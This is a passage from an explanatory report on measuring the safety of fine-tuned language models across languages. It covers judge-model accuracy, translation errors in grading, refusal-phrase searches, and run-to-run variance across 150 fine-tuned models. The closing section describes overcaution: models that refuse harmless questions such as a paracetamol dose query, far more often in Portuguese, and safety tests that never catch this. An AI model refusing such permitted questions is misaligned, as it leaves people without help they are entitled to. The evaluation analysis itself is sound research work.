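κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the graders each marked half of the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed on 90.5% of answers. So even a well-tested English judge could disagree with people on about one answer in ten.

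Safety examples can affect the judge's accuracy by changing the language of the model's replies. After English-only training, the small RefusEU model often stopped replying in the user's language. If many of its replies are in English, an English-centered judge will detect more of the harmful ones. A model trained on translated examples may keep replying in Slovak, where the same judge misses more harmful replies, so the translated examples would look more effective than they are.

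Hawkins and colleagues translated answers into English before grading them. This lets the judge work in its strongest language but adds the translator's errors. A translator can replace a slur with a neutral word, or turn a garbled reply into fluent advice that appears harmful. If the translator is weaker in some languages, as theirs was in Irish and Tagalog, part of a measured difference in safety between languages may be due to translation quality.

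### Refusals without the usual words

Some researchers search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I can't help" instead of using a judge. An English list of phrases misses a refusal in Portuguese and counts it as a harmful answer. The list can also miss refusals in English. When Fraser and colleagues asked one of their Llama models for an insult aimed at Asian students, it called the user xenophobic and told them to be ashamed. The judge correctly counted this as a refusal, but a search for common refusal phrases would probably have missed it. A search can also count a harmful reply as a refusal if the reply begins with an apology and then gives the harmful information.

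Incoherent replies are also hard to classify. If researchers count them as safe, a model can seem safer because it has stopped writing intelligible Swahili. If they count them as failures, as the self-distillation study did, the harmful-answer rate no longer measures how much danger the model poses.

A reply can also be coherent but useless. When a user asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, one Llama model responded with a harmless remark about the economy. The judge marked the request as fulfilled, although Perspective API gave the reply a toxicity score of only 0.04. A Mistral model's reply to the same request scored 0.90. Each reply counts as one harmful answer in the overall rate. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how harmful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Toxicity scores are hard to use for this across languages because Perspective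 API works unevenly.

### What 150 fine-tuned models showed about chance

Results would vary from one run to the next even if the judge made no errors. Fine-tuning software makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, based on a number called the seed. Answers can also vary because the model sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. The temperature controls how often this happens, and at a temperature of 0 it never does.

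Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two public sets of ordinary English instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples from each. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 versions. Another 50 came from training Llama on answers it had written itself. They tested the models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, the set of 440 harmful requests that Hawkins and colleagues also used.

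In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly with the same data and settings, Llama had a harmful-answer rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The tests used a temperature of 0.7, so randomness in training and in generating the answers both contributed. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores, which generally varied more than those from repeated tests of the original model.

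Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful-answer rate in every Llama setup but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges for individual Llama models overlapped considerably, so a researcher who tested only one model could have found the opposite.

Despite this variation, training on the standard Dolly and Alpaca answers substantially raised the harmful-answer rate in every setup, and training Llama on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. One pass through its own Dolly answers made Llama slightly safer. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that ordinary data do little harm when the responses in them are ones the model would have given anyway.

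The exact rates may not apply to a typical customer's model. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but it links to versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training, which may have refused few harmful requests even before fine-tuning. The study also covers only English and small models. Results can vary much more elsewhere, as they did across Paramkusham's three runs of the same finance job.

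### How chance can hide or imitate a difference

Suppose a customer wants to know whether translated safety examples work better than English ones. It trains one model with each set and compares their harmful-answer rates. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of d, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of

d · √(2/n)

Let d be 3 percentage points. This is plausible because a range of nine points over five runs, as in the extreme Llama case, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. The figures in the table hold if the rates follow a normal distribution.

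| | One run per dataset | Five runs per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Chance that two equally good datasets differ by 4 points or more | 35% | 4% |
| Chance that a dataset that is truly 4 points better looks worse | 17% | 2% |

With one run per dataset, the customer would see a difference of at least 4 points about a third of the time even if the datasets were equally good. If translated examples really lowered the rate from 20% to 16%, they would look worse than the English ones in about one comparison in six. Many comparisons between safety datasets in the studies above use single runs and find differences of only a few points.

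More runs reduce this error but don't correct for a judge that is consistently worse in one language. They also help less when a test has few requests on the topic being studied. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each of its 44 topics, so one changed answer moves a topic's rate by ten percentage points.

### Measuring excess refusal

Microsoft and OpenAI describe tests for harmful output but none for excess refusal, so a model that refused everything could presumably pass their checks.

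Customers of a pharmacy chain in Brazil might ask a model for the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. The question is harmless, and the answer is on the package. But a model trained to refuse requests about overdoses may refuse this question too, because it uses some of the same words. The table gives invented results for such a model, with 100 harmless questions in each group.

| Harmless questions | Refused in English | Refused in Portuguese |
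|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects | 1 | 2 |
| Medicine | 3 | 24 |

A test of everyday questions in Portuguese would show that the model understands the language and rarely refuses, and a medical test in English would show that it can discuss doses. Neither would show that it refuses to help almost a quarter of the pharmacy's customers, and the average over all 400 questions, 7.5%, would make the problem look much smaller than it is. A real model's behavior can differ this much between languages, as Apertus-8B's did between Yoruba and Zulu after Neuwinger and colleagues' safety training.

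Grading these answers takes some knowledge of the field as well as the language. A reply that gives the correct dose and adds "I can't replace your doctor" is useful, but a search for refusal phrases might count it as a refusal. The same search would miss a reply that only suggests asking a pharmacist, even though it leaves the question unanswered. But that suggestion might be the best answer to a question about a dangerous combination of drugs.
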